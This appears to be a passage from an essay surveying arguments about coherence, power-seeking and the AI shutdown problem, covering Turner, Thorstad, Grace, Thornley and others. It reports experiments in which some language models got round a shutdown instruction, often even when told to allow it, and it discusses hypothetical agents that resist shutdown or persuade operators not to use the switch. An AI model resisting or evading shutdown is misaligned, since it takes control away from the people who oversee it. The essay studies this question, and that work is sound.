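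The ½ in the bottom row depends on the odd assumption that the robot's button presses still count as different after shutdown, when the buttons do nothing. If a robot that is off takes no actions, only one history follows shutdown, and the share is the same as in the row above. Turner's model fits an agent that continues to act after losing control of what it observes. The difference between the lower two rows also depends on whether the agent observes its own actions. Turner notes that including the agent's last action in its next observation turns action-observation histories into observation histories, so a camera pointed at the buttons would be enough to remove the convergence.

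Turner's theorems don't themselves assume that all rankings are equally likely. Suppose a robot gives darkness a utility of 3, red 2, green 1 and blue 0, so it accepts shutdown. Of the 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four colours, 18 favour staying on. The same is true of any four different numbers. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved a general version for Markov decision processes. If the states an agent can reach after one action include a relabelled copy of those it can reach after another, and no other action leads to either set of states, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as the second.

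They also define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent can expect to do from there when we don't yet know its rewards. If each colour's utility is a random number between 0 and 1, the highest of three is ¾ on average, while the utility of darkness alone is ½ on average. So the robot has more power if it stays on.

Every set of von Neumann-Morgenstern preferences corresponds to a utility function, so the same shares apply to preferences. Turner concludes that if an agent satisfies the axioms over final states, that is some evidence that it will keep its options open, but if it satisfies them over action-observation histories, that is no evidence that it will.

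One of Turner's readers described an experiment that illustrates the counting. Chess programs usually look several moves ahead and score the positions they could reach. When programmers replaced the scores with random numbers, programs that looked further ahead still beat those that didn't. The programs that looked further ahead tended to choose moves that left their pieces with more legal moves later, because a branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random score. The scores applied to positions, not to the sequences of moves that led to them.

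In 2023 Turner added a note to his post on observation histories, calling the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He had come to think it was a mistake to treat the rewards used in training as the trained system's goals, or to assume that real policies are optimal.

### Why should the rankings be equally likely?

Counting can also support the opposite conclusion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state involves a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If the robot with the lamp can choose among nine such dreams after shutdown and three outcomes if it avoids shutdown, three quarters of the rankings now favour shutdown.

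If this count predicts behaviour well, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent wouldn't care which sheep it was counting, then the argument relies on what the agent cares about, and the original count has the same weakness. Debates about redescription raise a similar problem, since splitting one outcome into two can change the result even though the world hasn't changed.

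Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by reassigning their utilities. He assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder as options, helping comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings, but adding them doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

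In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training in the argument. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behaviour in training, and consider a situation where it can reach only states it didn't encounter in training. If a reward function favours shutdown there, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to produces a function that favours staying on, provided the agent gives enough weight to future rewards. When there are many such states, only a small minority of the reward functions the agent could have learned favour shutdown.

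Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that training also affects what agents do in situations they haven't met before. A system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even though its training never included albino snakes. This seems a fair criticism of assigning reward functions equal probabilities, but it doesn't show which ones training makes likely.

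We might instead give simpler utility functions more weight. A commenter on Turner's work argued that this would change little, because swapping two outcomes adds only a fixed amount to the length of a function's description. The commenter later withdrew the argument but still expected a weaker version of the result to hold in practice.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds only limited convergence even if we do choose an agent's desires at random. In his model, rational agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more choices later. He finds no tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. As Thorstad explains, Gallow also doubts that an agent would keep its options open by disempowering humans, since it would then have fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that these tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe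 weakly at best.

### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on training

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Shah was criticising, replied in the comments on Shah's post. He accepts that a strange enough preference over histories could justify an agent's paying to trade in circles, but thinks this is irrelevant. He argues that if training grades an AI on later results, as it does in almost any reinforcement learning environment, strategies that go round in circles score badly. Natural selection has had a similar effect on animals. He therefore expects agents that mostly behave as if they ranked outcomes.

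The researcher Steven Byrnes answered that this is a good argument with two separate parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, meaning what happens later. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist shutdown. Shah's point was only that the argument needs both parts. Yudkowsky's remark about training supports the first, and Byrnes agrees that companies already train AI in this way, especially on problems with checkable answers. But that is a prediction about what developers will do, and no coherence theorem implies it.

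Another commenter complained that Byrnes was defining "coherence argument" too narrowly, since people use the term for the whole family of arguments, including Yudkowsky's. Byrnes replied with the example of a classroom stock market. The pupils don't care how much play money they have, but they care a lot about getting prices to hit funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Anyone who wanted play money could make easy profits, but nobody takes them. The commenter answered that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to people who traded consistently.

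That answer works if some of the pupils want money, because in a market the people who keep their money have more influence later. Training has a similar effect if developers grade an AI on results. As Byrnes argues, both effects depend on what the process rewards. Training that graded each action without regard to its results could favour different agents.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah objects only to deriving goal-directedness from the axioms. He doesn't deny that people are likely to build goal-directed AI, and he says that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

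Caring about the future doesn't require a utility function over final states either. One commenter points out that the arguments still work if an agent cares about several future times, or about a long period as a whole, but begin to fail when it cares more about its immediate actions than about what they cause. A comment on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* proposes replacing "act somewhat like VNM-agents" with "care about what will happen in the future". Even an AI that values honesty and wants to remain honest later would then have some reason to protect itself, unless something else it cares about outweighs this.

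### Grace's force towards coherence

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends a weaker connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. She agrees that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but gives two reasons why coherence can still affect how an agent behaves. First, coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Second, an agent whose behaviour looks coherent may still have conflicting preferences. For example, two couples might both be sitting in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. They behave the same way for now, but we expect the second couple to drive off once they agree.

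Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership to add morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less access than they had for $5. We could invent a preference for this exact sequence to make the choices consistent. But if the assistant only wants the user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, it has a reason to change. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

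Grace expects agents to resolve such conflicts in favour of something close to what they already wanted. If an agent is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a price of about twelve rather than develop a desire for one particular sequence of trades. It will also pursue its goals more effectively, because it no longer wastes effort working against itself.

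Grace describes an agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Whether this agent is consistent depends on the domain of its utility function. If a red ball on Tuesday is a different outcome from a red ball on Wednesday, the agent is already consistent and has no internal reason to change. Its makers may still want to change it if they value red balls equally on all days. Grace's argument therefore gives agents a reason to become more consistent about whatever they already care about, but it doesn't establish whether that will be results, actions or whole histories.

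Grace cautions that nobody knows how strong the force is, that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply at all to a system with nothing like preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) likewise describes a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence, and arguably towards goals, in systems that are already somewhat goal-directed. One critic of Grace's essay noted that in a footnote she identifies preferences partly by the behaviour they tend to produce. Shah's objection applies again if we can find out an agent's preferences only from its behaviour.

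### Agents that value their own actions

More recently, some writers on AI safety have used the freedom to define utility over trajectories to design safer agents. One of them describes a financial trading agent that copies a program, except when the program would break the law. The program chooses trades only to maximise profit. The agent gets a utility of 1 for doing what the program would do if that is legal, 1 for making no trade if it is illegal, and 0 for anything else. This applies Shah's construction to a policy that somebody might want. The agent earns as much as the program except where the program would have broken the law.

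Such an agent is difficult to train because developers can measure a day's profit at once, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. They could first train a profit-seeking agent and then train another system to imitate its legal trades, but this might roughly double the cost, and it wouldn't help if the first agent were already too dangerous to run. A method called MONA avoids some of these problems by rewarding an agent for its current step and for an overseer's approval of its action, but not for later results.

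A utility function can also make a rule permanent. Suppose the robot with the lamp has a utility of 0 if it ever disables its off switch, and otherwise a positive utility that depends on the lamp's final colour. It will then avoid disabling the switch, whichever final colour it prefers. This takes very little memory, since the robot only needs to record whether it has broken the rule.

But a robot with this utility function could still persuade its operators not to use the switch. We want the operators to stay in control, and a commenter on Turner's work points out that this depends partly on what would happen if they tried to switch the robot off. If they never try, the trajectory may not include this information, just as it didn't include what Barbara would have done if you had stayed. Another critic of these proposals argues that a utility function that dealt with all such cases would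 be complicated, so training would be unlikely to produce it. It is hard to tell whether this is right until someone writes the function down.

### Does the history include the request?

Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown relies on a similar choice of outcomes. In 2024 he considered an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave the button alone or press it. He proved that an agent meeting six conditions will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. Most of the conditions, such as transitivity and a weak form of independence, are familiar from decision theory. One condition limits the domain by requiring the agent to be indifferent between histories that differ only in what it does to the button.

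Thorstad objects that this becomes much less plausible once histories include what people have asked for. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. For the dog, "eats it" and "eats it after being told to drop it" are different outcomes. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes could be indifferent to touching the button when nobody has asked it to shut down, but strongly opposed to blocking the button when somebody has. A request could also change the agent's beliefs, by giving it evidence that carrying on might be disastrous.

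Thornley doubts that developers can reliably train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Experiments so far give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would switch them off. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, this fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The instruction clearly affected o3 and GPT-5, but we can't tell whether they valued complying with it or took it as better information about their task.

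### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

In 2025 Thornley proposed a way to make agents accept shutdown even if developers fail to give them good values. Under this proposal, an agent should have preferences between trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but never between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

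This seems to imply that the agent would sometimes resist shutdown and sometimes not. Thornley answers that in the real world it will never choose between definite lengths. A competent agent gives every possible length some probability whatever it does, and its actions only change how likely each length is. Consider an agent that cares only about paperclips:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps |
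|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |

An ordinary maximiser of expected paperclips would resist shutdown, because resisting yields 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 paperclips on average, while allowing shutdown yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. But for either trajectory length, resisting yields one paperclip fewer than allowing shutdown. Its average is higher only because it makes the longer trajectory more likely.

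Thornley's argument that the agent will allow shutdown needs two more conditions. First, the agent's lack of preference must extend from trajectories to lotteries whose possible lengths differ. Second, an agent that lacks a preference between some options must be unwilling to give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, if an ice cream shop chose your flavour by spinning a wheel and you had no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay a dollar to make pistachio more likely. These conditions imply what Thornley calls Neutrality: if two lotteries have the same possible lengths, and one is at least as good given each length and better given some length, the agent chooses that one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths. The agent therefore allows shutdown in the table.

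Neutrality doesn't determine whether an agent invests. Suppose it values money in its user's account. It can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is better if it shuts down early, and the second if it doesn't. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences between trajectories of the same length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Developers then train the agent to value a dollar in a short trajectory, for example, as much as a dollar in a long one.

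If we also assume transitivity and a weak form of independence, the agent has to invest. By Neutrality, investing is better than an even chance of losing 10 cents in a short trajectory or gaining $2.90 in a long one. Moving $1.50 from the long trajectory to the short one makes this lottery neither better nor worse, and leaves a gain of $1.40 in each. By Neutrality again, that is better than taking the $1 now, which gives $1 in each.

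Thornley proves that in general such an agent chooses the option with the higher total when you add up the expected utilities for each possible length, without weighting them by how likely that length is. The agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. It can still plan for the long term, as people would if they believed they couldn't change their chance of dying.

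An agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length might also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it works, it has a 99 percent chance of staying on and earning another $100, but if it steals, that chance is only 1 percent. On average, working yields $100 and stealing yields $3. The agent steals anyway, because stealing yields a dollar more if it is shut down early and a dollar more if it stays on, and it doesn't compare across the two cases. Thornley replies that the agent will still let people shut it down, and that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing.

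His result also requires resisting shutdown to have some downside for the agent. He thinks it almost always will, because resisting takes time and energy. One exception would be an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Another would be an agent that takes its success in resisting as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make more paperclips if it resists and survives.

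To train such agents, Thornley's collaborators reward them less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length. In experiments that Carissa Cullen and colleagues published in 2026, agents move around small grids collecting coins, and can press a button to delay shutdown. Cullen and colleagues measure how evenly an agent spreads its choices over different lengths, and how many coins it collects compared with the maximum for each length:

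Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (average coins collected given length l) / (most coins an agent could collect on average given length l)

The trained agents come close to the maximum on both measures. Thorstad argues that the second measure, Usefulness, leaves out a large loss. Suppose the best an agent can do is one coin in a short game and ten in a long one. An agent that chooses each length half the time and collects every coin it can has a perfect Usefulness score but collects only 5.5 coins on average. An agent that always presses the button collects ten. Thorstad compares the first agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not having paid. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

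Outside such games, the agent could lose even more. If pressing the button meant giving up anything, however small, Neutrality would lead the agent never to press it, even to gain ten coins instead of one. How much this matters depends on who decides when the agent shuts down. Users who want the ten coins can leave the agent running themselves, but if it has to act to keep itself running, it won't.
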